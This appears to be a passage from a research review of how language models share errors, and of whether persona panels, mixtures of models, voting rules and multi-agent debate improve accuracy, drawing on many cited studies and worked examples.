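Other shared errors may be differences of interpretation. Where all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", a label that people seldom chose in the test as a whole. The models may apply the word to more pairs than most people do. If so, they share a convention that differs from the human one, and it is debatable whether that is a mistake.

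People also make correlated errors on ambiguous items. Kohli randomly drew ten human labels for each item and found that they counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test set. Nine labels, to match the nine models, would count as about 3.9 to 5.5. Since the labels for any given item were drawn independently, all of this correlation comes from differences between items. Phi was about 0.08 to 0.16 for people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Ambiguity therefore probably explains some of the models' overlap, but the models agree on wrong labels more than people do.

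Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated difficulty from the models' answers instead of from people. Garg is also one of the researchers behind the 60 per cent figure. They assumed that the chance of model j being right about item i is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ converts the score in brackets into a probability, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Any correlation left after fitting this formula is more than ability and difficulty can explain. On data from the same two leaderboards, taking difficulty into account greatly reduced the leftover correlation, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

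The models may have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them, but the method could also hide shared mistakes, because it treats a question as hard when many models get it wrong. If every developer's training text contained the same myth, the formula would attribute the resulting mistake to the question. Jo and colleagues showed that this can happen. They first fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, which seemed almost unrelated. The estimated correlation among those models rose when the researchers added models from other companies, which got different questions right.

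Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any pattern of joint mistakes. Answers alone therefore can't show whether the questions or the models cause the shared mistakes, and the result depends on what the analyst counts as difficulty. When the researchers allowed models in the Hugging Face data to have two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters matched who had built the models, and what they had built them from, better than they matched strengths in particular subjects. Some of the similarity in these data probably comes from how developers made the models. The Helm data are consistent with either explanation.

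If nine models all answer a question wrongly, their majority vote is wrong whether the question was hard or they had learned the same falsehood. But a model with different training might correct the falsehood, whereas a hard question may need a better model or a way to check the answer.

Human accuracy gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models chose the better explanation of a situation in 160 items. People were right 84.6 per cent of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7 per cent of the time, about chance, on items that at least three quarters got wrong. Most of the models' shared failures on this test were therefore on questions that people also found hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a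 similar result on short problems about everyday causes, where changing one word misled people and many different models in the same way.

Even these results may occur because the items are difficult for any reasoner, or because the models learned common human errors from human writing. Items that people find easy and models get wrong are better evidence of a cause specific to the models, and Kohli's clearest sentence pairs include some.

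### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys can inflate the measured correlation between models' errors, but models still share real mistakes when the keys are right. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims. One set consists of simple statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72", and has almost no errors in its answer key. The mean correlation between two models' errors on this set was still 0.28. It was 0.24 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions and has the least reliable answer key of the five. If wrong keys were the main cause of the correlation, it should have been much higher on TruthfulQA.

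### Shared text, copied answers and similar training

The most obvious influence that different models share is their training text. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), large training collections often contain factual errors, and models with only pre-training can repeat them. Post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If two companies collect the same false statement, both may produce models that repeat it, unless one of them corrects it later.

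Overlapping training text also explains why models share gaps in knowledge. Two models whose training ended before December 2022 will both name France as world football champions, whoever made them, while one whose training ended a year later can name Argentina. A second model helps with such a question because its training data includes text that the first model's lacks, so a model from the same company with a later cutoff could help just as well.

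Mistakes could spread directly between models if one company trains its model on answers written by a rival's chatbot. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out copying within a company but not between companies. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 suggest a common origin, but they don't show whether text or weights were copied.

Near-copies of a model can also distort general conclusions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Among 24 models, the strongest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After removing the effect of letters on guesses, Ali found a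 barely detectable remaining pattern and traced it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and the same small model.

Similar post-training may be another reason different models make the same mistakes. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much of the sameness in models' writing comes from this stage. They sampled two series of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive points in post-training, collecting 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. After the first step, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and answers, its responses to a request already read like paraphrases of one another. Later steps made them only slightly more alike.

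To find out whether the examples themselves caused this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model on about a thousand of them, including 30 metaphors on other subjects. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model tended to compare it to a river, which none of the metaphors had done. After the researchers added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still used a river in 48 per cent of its answers. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven repetitions. A single example of an image that the model already favoured had a much stronger effect, and for one subject that image then appeared in 92 per cent of answers.

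The experiment suggests that post-training strengthens preferences a model acquired in pre-training and rarely creates new ones. This could explain why instruction-trained models show a stronger trend towards similar mistakes. But Fortier and colleagues measured how much one model repeats itself in creative writing, not whether two models make the same factual errors, so their result supports the explanation only indirectly.

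Models can also share habits unrelated to knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Although there was no right answer, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for any overall preference for one letter, so the models must have responded similarly to the strings themselves, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them.

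The result rules out shared factual knowledge as the only cause of agreement. It doesn't show that such habits cause many mistakes on real questions, where a model usually has better grounds for choosing an answer. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would need to train several models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text or their post-training. Comparing finished commercial models can't separate the causes, because they vary together and companies publish few details of their training data.

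### Does choosing another family help?

Developers who want a second opinion from a different model often pick one from another company. Three sets of measurements can be used to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues based theirs on probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model represents a claim as true. The researchers built them in two ways.

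| Measurement | Phi, same family | Phi, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixture of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Phi is lower across families in every row, but not by much. At Kohli's values, two models from one family count as 1.39 independent votes and two from different families as 1.44. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and the models in its three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a phi of 0.60, well above the 0.44 between OpenAI's two models.

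The gap was larger with the first type of probe that Gorbett and colleagues used, where phi fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, even though phi fell.

This is because joint error is the sum of the overlap that would occur by chance, p₁p₂, and a part that depends on phi. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families. With the first type of probe, the part that depends on phi fell from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent of false claims, but the chance part rose from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent. About half of the joint error was chance overlap, so a moderate fall in phi could remove only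 about one percentage point. With the second type, the two parts changed by equal amounts in opposite directions, so joint error stayed at 8.4 per cent.

Individual pairs differed far more than this. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, depending on the models and the type of claim. The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than its family.

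After allowing for capability and subject, Li and Hai also found no clear extra correlation between models of the same family on items that didn't deserve approval. The 95 per cent interval included zero, though a modest effect remains possible. Among open models from different families, the mean latent correlation was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. Both figures are well below the median of 1.00 for repeated samples of one model on the same items, so errors were less correlated across different models than within one model.

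Error correlations between models from different families also varied widely. If voters are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of them would still make 21 per cent as many errors as a single voter at the 5th percentile of the measured correlations, and 90 per cent as many at the 95th. A developer with a few hundred marked questions can learn more about how often two models make the same mistakes by testing them than by looking up who made them.

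It may still help to have a model's work judged by a model from another family. In a test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked free-form answers without an answer key. It accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent to 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge from another company that makes the same mistakes would therefore be just as lenient.

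### Can a poll strengthen a misconception?

If models share a misconception, polling more of them produces a larger majority for the wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this usually happens when nothing outside the group of models can check the answers. They asked five open models from three families each question 25 times per model, and also pooled the 125 answers. The questions were all yes-or-no or true-or-false: 100 about facts, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

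The study tested five ways of combining the answers, including a simple majority and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence, and none reliably beat a single sample. On the questions about future events, every method stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the expert questions, single samples from the five models were right 10 to 28 per cent of the time, and majority votes did no better overall. As the number of votes increased, agreement rose but accuracy did not.

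The low scores on the expert questions exaggerate the problem. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had failed, so it partly selects for mistakes the models share. A majority vote will do badly on such questions even if it works well on ordinary ones.

On the common-sense questions, voting lowered one model's accuracy from 65.0 to 41.2 per cent. For a vote to do that, the model must have been right in at least 40 per cent of its samples on the questions where the majority was wrong, so its answers must have been close to evenly split on more than half of the test. But in the same study, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with such even splits. The drop may come from a difference in how single answers and votes were prompted or scored, so it is weak evidence about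 polling.

Voting also helped in some cases, such as raising GPT-oss-20b's score on the factual questions from 74.0 to 79.9 per cent. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 72 to 88, so the test is too small to confirm or rule out a gain of a few points. The experiments show that voting is unreliable on these questions, but they don't show that it never works.

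The strongest evidence of shared mistakes comes from mathematics, where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 samples for each of 128 problems. When several models were wrong about a problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so two that made unrelated mistakes would almost never match. The 53 per cent is therefore more striking than the 60 per cent on Helm, where picking at random would give 33 per cent. Some of the agreement may still come from errors in the answer keys.

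One of the five voting rules was designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each voter answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80 per cent say yes. The 20 per cent who know that it is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. If the average prediction is 92 per cent yes, the rule correctly picks "no", because 20 per cent chose it and only 8 per cent were expected to.

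The rule needs a minority who know the answer and know that others don't. On the expert questions, reversing its choices would have been right 80 per cent of the time. On other sets, reversing them was no better than chance. The models predicted one another's votes much better than they identified the truth, so there was little of the surprise that the rule depends on. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions instead to flag questions on which the models may share a mistake, and sending those questions to a search engine, another tool or a person.

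## Persona panels compared with mixtures of models

A developer who has the budget for nine answers to a question could take them all from the best available model, using either one prompt or several personas, or could take some from other models. Different models usually share fewer mistakes than personas on one model do, but a second-best model also makes more mistakes. The members of a mixture are therefore less accurate on average, but their mistakes are easier to outvote.

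Suppose the best model is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A majority vote among three copies that always agree is also right 80 per cent of the time. Three voters with independent errors would match that if each were right about 71.3 per cent of the time, because 3p² − 2p³ is 0.8 when p is 0.713. But real models' errors are far from independent. At a latent correlation of 0.58, Li and Hai's average for different models, even an unlimited number of voters would each have to be right about 74 per cent of the time to match the best model.

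### When a weaker member helps

Now suppose the panel keeps one copy of the best model and adds two weaker ones. The weaker models change the result only when they agree with each other and outvote the best model. If the best model is right 80 per cent of the time, its odds of being right are 4 to 1. A model that is right two thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1, and two such models with independent errors have combined odds of 4 to 1 when they agree. Adding the weaker models therefore breaks even if each is right two thirds of the time. If they are right less often than that, they overrule the best model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

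If the newcomers share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence and they need to be more accurate. A developer can check whether they are accurate enough, without assuming anything about independence, by taking the marked questions where both newcomers disagree with the best model and counting how often the newcomers are right and how often the best model is.

For numerical estimates, Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for the trade:

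(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose an event happened in 1950, and two personas date it to 1940 and 1970. Their average squared error is 250 and their disagreement is 225, so the panel's guess of 1955 has a squared error of 25. If both personas say 1940, their average squared error is only 100, but they have no disagreement to subtract, so the panel's squared error is also 100.

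A majority vote has no such guarantee. On yes-or-no questions, the majority's error rate equals the members' average error rate, minus the share of all votes that are wrong and outvoted, plus the share that are right and outvoted. In the earlier example of two three-member panels with the same error rates and phi, no right votes were outvoted in the better panel. In the worse one, 8 per cent of votes were right and outvoted and 4 per cent were wrong and outvoted, so the majority's error rate was 4 percentage points higher than a single member's.

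### "Diversity trumps ability"

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of mixed teams. Each solver in their model starts from a possible solution and improves it until stuck, and then another solver takes over. They assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one gets stuck short of it some other solver can make progress, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a big pool does better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

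The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem as stated needs an extra assumption, and that even with it the theorem proves very little. As the pool grows, it contains many copies of the best solver, so the group of the best individuals consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group is large enough to include every type of solver, including the best. The theorem therefore compares one solver with all of them working together.

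Treating team members as clones is unrealistic for human experts but fairly accurate for repeated samples from a language model. Hong and Page's theorem still doesn't apply to a vote, because it assumes that solvers can always tell when a solution is better than the last one. If one member finds the right answer and the others agree on a wrong one, the group in the theorem keeps the right answer, while a majority vote discards it. The theorem fits tasks with a verifier, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

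### Adding personas and adding models

Yang and colleagues compared persona panels and mixtures directly, using the three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. They tested panels of 2 to 16 members on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, logic, medicine, popular misconceptions, school science (the ARC test) and common sense. The last column of the table shows the best average score at any panel size. K* measures how differently the members write.

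| Panel | K* on ARC | Accuracy on ARC | Best vote accuracy, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 1.201 | 81.3% | 65.5% |
| Personas on one model | 1.349 | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Three models, no personas | 1.245 | 83.8% | 71.5% |
| Three models with personas | 1.521 | 87.5% | 76.9% |

On ARC, personas raised K* more than three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. The personas evidently wrote differently from one another but made much the same mistakes.

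Yang and colleagues also found that K* predicts accuracy better when it is computed only from the responses of members who are right. But part of that link is automatic, because K* can't exceed the number of responses it measures, so a panel with more correct members can score higher.

The first two rows of the table make mixing look better than it is, because each averages three single-model panels, including one built on the weakest model. Someone choosing a single model would try to pick the best. Yang and colleagues list each model's scores with and without personas only for the logic test. Without personas, mixtures of four or more members beat the best single-model panel there by 4.0 to 5.6 points. With personas on both sides, the mixture ranged from 1.6 points below the best single model to 4.0 above it. The test has 126 questions, so that is a range from two questions worse to five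 questions better. (The paper also gives leads of up to 14 points, but those come from debates.)

In the paper, two members with different models and personas scored 67.7 per cent, while 16 identical members scored 65.3. The gain has to come from better members, because a vote between two members can't be expected to beat the better one. When they agree, the vote adds nothing, and when they disagree, it is a tie. Breaking ties at random gives the average of their scores, and always favouring one member gives that member's score. On school arithmetic problems, a single member scored 50.8 per cent and a two-member mixture without personas scored 86.5. Yang and colleagues do not say which two of the three models made up the pair.

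Personas added 5.3 points to the mixtures' best score but only 0.5 to the single models'. Mixtures may gain more because they have more close votes. A single model tends to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong about a question, so a persona that shifts its success rate by a tenth seldom changes the majority. When three models disagree, the average success rate is closer to one half, and the same shift can decide the vote. Personas improve the score only if they shift more close votes towards the right answer than away from it.

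The logic test doesn't fit that explanation, because personas usually added 10 to 12 points to Llama's votes there and only 3 to 10 to the mixture's. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because what appear to be the same mixtures, with 16 members, average 73.6 and 81.1 per cent on the seven tests, higher than the best scores in the table.

Some of the gain from personas may have come from clearer instructions. In an extra experiment on the logic test, two members running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 0 per cent when they were identical and 35.7 per cent when they had personas. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the score of zero suggests that the marking program couldn't read the format of the model's answers. The personas probably corrected the format, which would raise accuracy even if every member made the same mistakes.

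### A ladder of persona diversity

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared panels that produced the same number of answers, so that none gained from having more votes. They used 23 open models, most of them small, from eleven developers, and 100 questions from each of four tests, which covered arithmetic, school word problems, academic knowledge and common sense. On average across the four tests, one answer from one model scored 80.4 per cent, and a vote over nine samples scored 84.8 per cent. Three personas that each answered three times, reading one another's answers between rounds, scored 81.9 per cent.

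To find out whether the personas were too different or too similar, Ferreira and colleagues built a ladder of persona teams for each model. They had written 50 moderate and 50 extreme personas, and drew the teams only from the extreme ones. They used the model's internal activity to turn each description into a list of numbers. For each of the 19,600 possible teams of three, they then calculated the determinant of the table of similarities between the descriptions. If every pair has similarity s, the determinant is 1 − 3s² + 2s³, which falls from 1 for unrelated descriptions to 0.5 when s is 0.5, about 0.03 when s is 0.9, and 0 for identical ones. The ladder has eleven steps, from the team with the lowest determinant to the one with the highest.

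The biggest loss came from using personas at all. The three most similar personas scored lower than three members who had the same discussion without personas, by 4.3 points on the word problems, 4.2 on academic knowledge and 7.3 on common sense. As teams became more varied, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. On academic knowledge, the most varied team recovered 2.9 of the 4.2 points lost.

Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a persona tax and suggest that playing a role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. They found that stronger models tended to lose less, which supports this explanation. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the pool, did better with varied personas than with nine plain samples, by 4 questions out of 100 on academic knowledge and 2 on common sense.

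The extreme personas are another possible cause. One was a Zen master who speaks only in koans, another was an infant too young to talk, and a third always argued against the majority. Unlike a domain expert's instructions, these conflict with giving a plain answer. With the most varied personas, Ministral-3-8B's score on the common-sense test fell from 72 to 39 per cent, which accounts for about a third of the average loss on that test. But 18 of the other 22 models also scored lower, so that model doesn't explain the whole loss. The experiment is good evidence against giving eccentric roles to small models, but weaker evidence about roles such as sceptic or specialist.

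It also provides little evidence about the value of separate mistakes. The determinant measured how different the prompts were, but across the ladder, teams with more varied prompts disagreed no more often in their first answers than teams with similar ones.

### Mixed teams and the strength of their members

Ferreira and colleagues also formed 80 teams of three different models, took three answers from each member and held a vote. They had sorted the models into strong, middling and weak groups by accuracy on three of the tests. Teams of three strong models scored 93.2 per cent, teams of three middling models 88.2, and teams of three weak ones 76.7. Replacing one strong member with a weak one lowered the score only to 92.2.

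One strong model with two weak ones scored 89.3 per cent, slightly more than three middling models. The strong model probably gives the same answer all three times while the weak ones give varying wrong answers, in which case the strong model's three votes out of nine can be enough to win.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend pooling the votes of different small models, because some weak and middling teams beat their best member by a wide margin. In 19 cases on the knowledge and common-sense tests, the average lead was 16.4 points. Those cases were not typical, because the same teams had already gained at least 10 points through discussion. The comparison is also between nine votes and one answer, and resampling alone can produce gains that large. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26 to 69 per cent on common sense by voting over nine of its own samples.

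A fairer test compares the mixture with a vote among nine samples of one model. Eight of the models available for the teams are classed as strong. With this kind of vote, they averaged 91.0 per cent on the four tests, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 93.5. The teams scored 93.2 per cent, which is above the strong models' average and about level with the best.

### Twenty-one judges

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel for a commercial task. Seven models from different developers were each run with three prompts, making 21 judges. Each judge read the descriptions of 12,726 products and decided whether a stated detail, such as a silver finish, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The prompts differed mainly in format and in how much guidance they gave, and only one assigned a role.

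The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they ran on the same model and 0.34 if they ran on different ones. Over all pairs it was 0.36, so the 21 votes counted as about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still right 95.2 per cent of the time, against 92.1 for the best single judge and 88.0 for the average one, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

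Three judges on different models, all with the same prompt, scored 91.8 per cent on average. Three judges on one model, each with a different prompt, scored 89.9. Varying the model gained 3.8 points over a single average judge, twice the 1.9 gained by varying the prompt. Going from one prompt to three added 2.0 points to the panel of seven models, so the extra prompts were just as useful in the mixture as on one model.

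These scores favour the full panel, because 88.9 per cent of the reference labels became final when the panel's majority agreed with a program's label. A judge who dissented from such a majority counted as wrong, even if the majority was mistaken. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 400 of these labels, and the expert rejected 12. At that rate, the panel's three-point lead over the best judge could disappear if that judge was usually right where the panel was wrong. A second expert rejected only 5, and at that rate the panel would keep at least a small lead.

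### The case against mixing

The advice to combine different models owes much to *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In this method, several models, called proposers, answer a request, and another model, the aggregator, merges their answers into a new one. Wang and colleagues tested it on 805 everyday instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each merged answer was better than a reference answer. The merged answers won 61.3 per cent of the time with six different proposers, compared with 56.7 per cent with six samples from a single proposer.

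Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison with the strongest of the six models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, as the single proposer, a method they named Self-MoA. This reversed the result, with six samples from WizardLM scoring 65.7 per cent and the mixture 59.1. On its own, WizardLM won 53.1 per cent of the time, while the other five models, which supplied five of the mixture's six answers, won between 25.4 and 43.9 per cent.

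A separate table in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper already contained a sign of this. It lists the score with each model as the only proposer. The 56.7 per cent in the main comparison matches the score for Qwen1.5-110B. With WizardLM as the only proposer, the score was 63.8 per cent, higher than the mixture's 61.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tried three small models, one best at general knowledge, one at reasoning about code and one at mathematics. In every subject, six samples from that subject's best model beat all 13 mixtures when the same aggregator merged the answers. The lead over the best mixture was 3.8 points for code, 0.8 for mathematics and only 0.1 for general knowledge.

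When the questions came from all three subjects and the developer had to choose one set of proposers for all of them, the best mixture scored 60.0 per cent and six samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7. Matching each question to the right specialist scored 62.7, so choosing the right model is better than mixing if a developer can tell what kind of question it is.

A mixture of two equally accurate models doesn't always beat repeated samples from one of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B were about equally good at general knowledge, but six Llama samples scored 71.3 per cent, three samples from each model scored 70.7 and six Qwen samples scored 69.0. In another test, Li and colleagues merged 30 samples from Qwen and then added answers from a second model. Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2 points, while answers from a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than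 1.5 points.

Across about 70 sets of proposers per subject, an increase of one standard deviation in the members' average accuracy went with an estimated gain of 4.5 points in the final score for code, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in the variety of their answers. For general knowledge, the gains were 2.6 and 1.8 points. The measure of variety is calculated in the same way as K*, so it reflects differences in the text, and the effect of members making separate mistakes could be larger.

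### Several readings of one question

*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) compares two kinds of panel. GPT-3.5 first rewrote each yes-or-no question in three ways. In one kind of panel, a single model answered all three versions, and in the other, three models answered the same version. Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the reading of a question works better than varying the model.

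This holds only for the best model in each group. The test compared two groups of three models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, on three sets of questions, for six comparisons in all. In each comparison, one model did better with three readings than the three-model vote did, and the other two did worse. It was also a poor test of mixing, because each mixture combined models of very different quality from a single developer.

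Meta's models probably gained so much because three attempts give a better chance of at least one clear answer, not because the vote corrected mistakes. The marking program counted an answer as wrong if it found no clear yes or no. On one set of questions, Llama 2 was right 8 to 10 per cent of the time on each reading, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but its three-reading vote scored 39 per cent. GPT-4 beat both kinds of panel on two of the three sets when it simply answered the original question.

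Varying how models interpret a question is promising. Rosales and Miret examined a sample of questions from one of the sets and judged a third of them ambiguous, and extra knowledge won't help a model that has misread a question. A persona may help if its role leads it to interpret the question differently.

### The average model or the best one

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The table compares mixtures with single-model panels that gave the same number of answers. The averages and the choice of the best model are based on each paper's scores.

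| Test | Average single-model panel | Mixture | Best single-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, logic, 16 votes, no personas | 43.1 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, strong models, 9 votes | 91.0 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 3 judges | 89.9 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 6 merged answers | 57.4 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Rosales and Miret, OpenAI models, one set of questions | 72.3 | 77.3 | 77.9 |

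The mixture beats the average single model in every row, but it beats the best single model only in the first. The three models in that row were almost equally accurate, at 42.1 to 44.4 per cent, while those in the last three rows differed much more in accuracy. This fits the calculation with odds, in which adding a second model helps only if it is nearly as good as the first or makes very different mistakes.

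The figures in the last column are also slightly too favourable, because the best model was chosen after the results were known. A developer may not know in advance which model will do best, and a mixture protects against a bad choice. In the labelling study, three prompts on the worst model scored 81.0 per cent, while the worst mixture of three models with three prompts each scored 91.9 per cent.

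How the panel combines its answers also matters. An aggregator that reads full answers can adopt a correct one that only one member gave, but weak answers can also mislead it. If a verifier can test every answer, the only downside of including a weak member that is occasionally right when the others are wrong is the extra compute.

### Choosing members by their measured mistakes

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how to choose panel members when accuracy and low correlation favor different models. They prove that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models, so a less accurate model can be worth including only when errors are correlated.

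They score a candidate by mutual information, the amount by which its vote reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. If errors are equally common whichever answer is correct, the information that a new member adds to a panel is

gain = I(its vote; correct answer) − I(its vote; earlier votes) + I(its errors; earlier errors)

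where I is the mutual information between two things. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes repeating what the panel has already said. The third is positive because members' votes can resemble each other just by being right, and only the part of the resemblance that comes from shared errors makes a known pattern that a good rule can use. For an exact copy of the first member, the three terms add up to zero.

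Here is what a second member would add to a first one that is right 80 per cent of the time and provides 0.278 bits on its own:

| Second member | Information added |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first | 0 bits |
| 80% accurate, phi of 0.5 with the first | 0.065 bits |
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.077 bits |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.182 bits |

The independent model adds slightly more information than the correlated one, although it makes 50 per cent more mistakes. But with only these two members, the extra information doesn't improve accuracy. The best rule still follows the 80 per cent model whenever they disagree, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent. Until more members join and can change the answer, the second vote only shows when to be less confident.

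Turkmen and colleagues build a panel one member at a time, each time adding the candidate with the largest gain. They report that this worked better than choosing the most accurate models on medical questions, academic questions and film reviews. A candidate can also be a model combined with a persona, so the same procedure can be used to choose between adding a new role and adding a new model. The procedure can't remove the limit on correlated panels. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if the models are equally accurate and every pair has the same latent correlation, even the best rule based on votes has the same limit as a majority vote.

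Another option is to keep the weaker members but give their votes less weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the member's accuracy, teams of two models gained about 1.2 points and teams of three about 0.3. Weighting by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a common formula, made the vote worse because the formula is meant for questions with two options. It gives a member that is right 40 per cent of the time a negative weight, so the member's vote counts against its own answer, even though with five options it is twice as accurate as guessing. Multiplying p/(1 − p) by the number of wrong options before taking the logarithm corrects this.

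Choosing a panel by its measured results can also select one that scored well by chance. Twenty candidates make 1,140 possible panels of three, and on a few hundred marked questions some of those panels will look better than they are. The chosen panel therefore needs a second test, on new questions, that compares it with the same number of samples from the best single model.

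## What discussion between personas does to their errors

Most of the panels compared so far vote without conferring. A scaffold can also let members read one another's answers before voting, so that one might notice another's mistake. Discussion can correct errors that a vote alone would keep, but it can also lead members to agree only because the others already do. The final votes look the same in both cases.

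### The debate procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that most later work follows. In the first round, each member answers the question alone. The scaffold then copies the other members' answers and reasoning into each member's prompt and asks for an updated answer. It can repeat this for several rounds before taking a majority vote. Ji's panel of three personas used one such exchange.

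One of the problems describes a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. A copy of ChatGPT guessed at the number of rubies and answered 225 gems. A second copy worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and gave the correct total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy corrected the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 in the next round.

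The second copy's answer supplied a step that the first had missed. It also made the first copy's next vote depend on the second copy's last one, so the two votes for 595 are no longer separate evidence for that number. If the second copy had made a plausible mistake, the same exchange could have spread it.

Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds scored 81.8 per cent on 100 arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0 per cent for a majority vote without discussion. On 100 school mathematics problems the scores were 85 and 81 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate sometimes reached the right answer when every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers can never do. Other debates ended in confident agreement on a wrong answer. In another test, telling the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the score on academic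 questions from 71.1 to 74.2 per cent.

Some of debate's early advantage may have come from how answers were scored. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used the earlier study's method of finding the final number in each answer, and debate scored 75.3 per cent on school mathematics against 67.0 per cent for a simple vote. When they told every member to write its final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 per cent and debate 88.7 per cent.

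### Why discussion might not help on average

Choi and colleagues also argue against expecting debate to bring members closer to the truth. In their model, a member's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A member with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. After each round, the member adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it has read, including its own.

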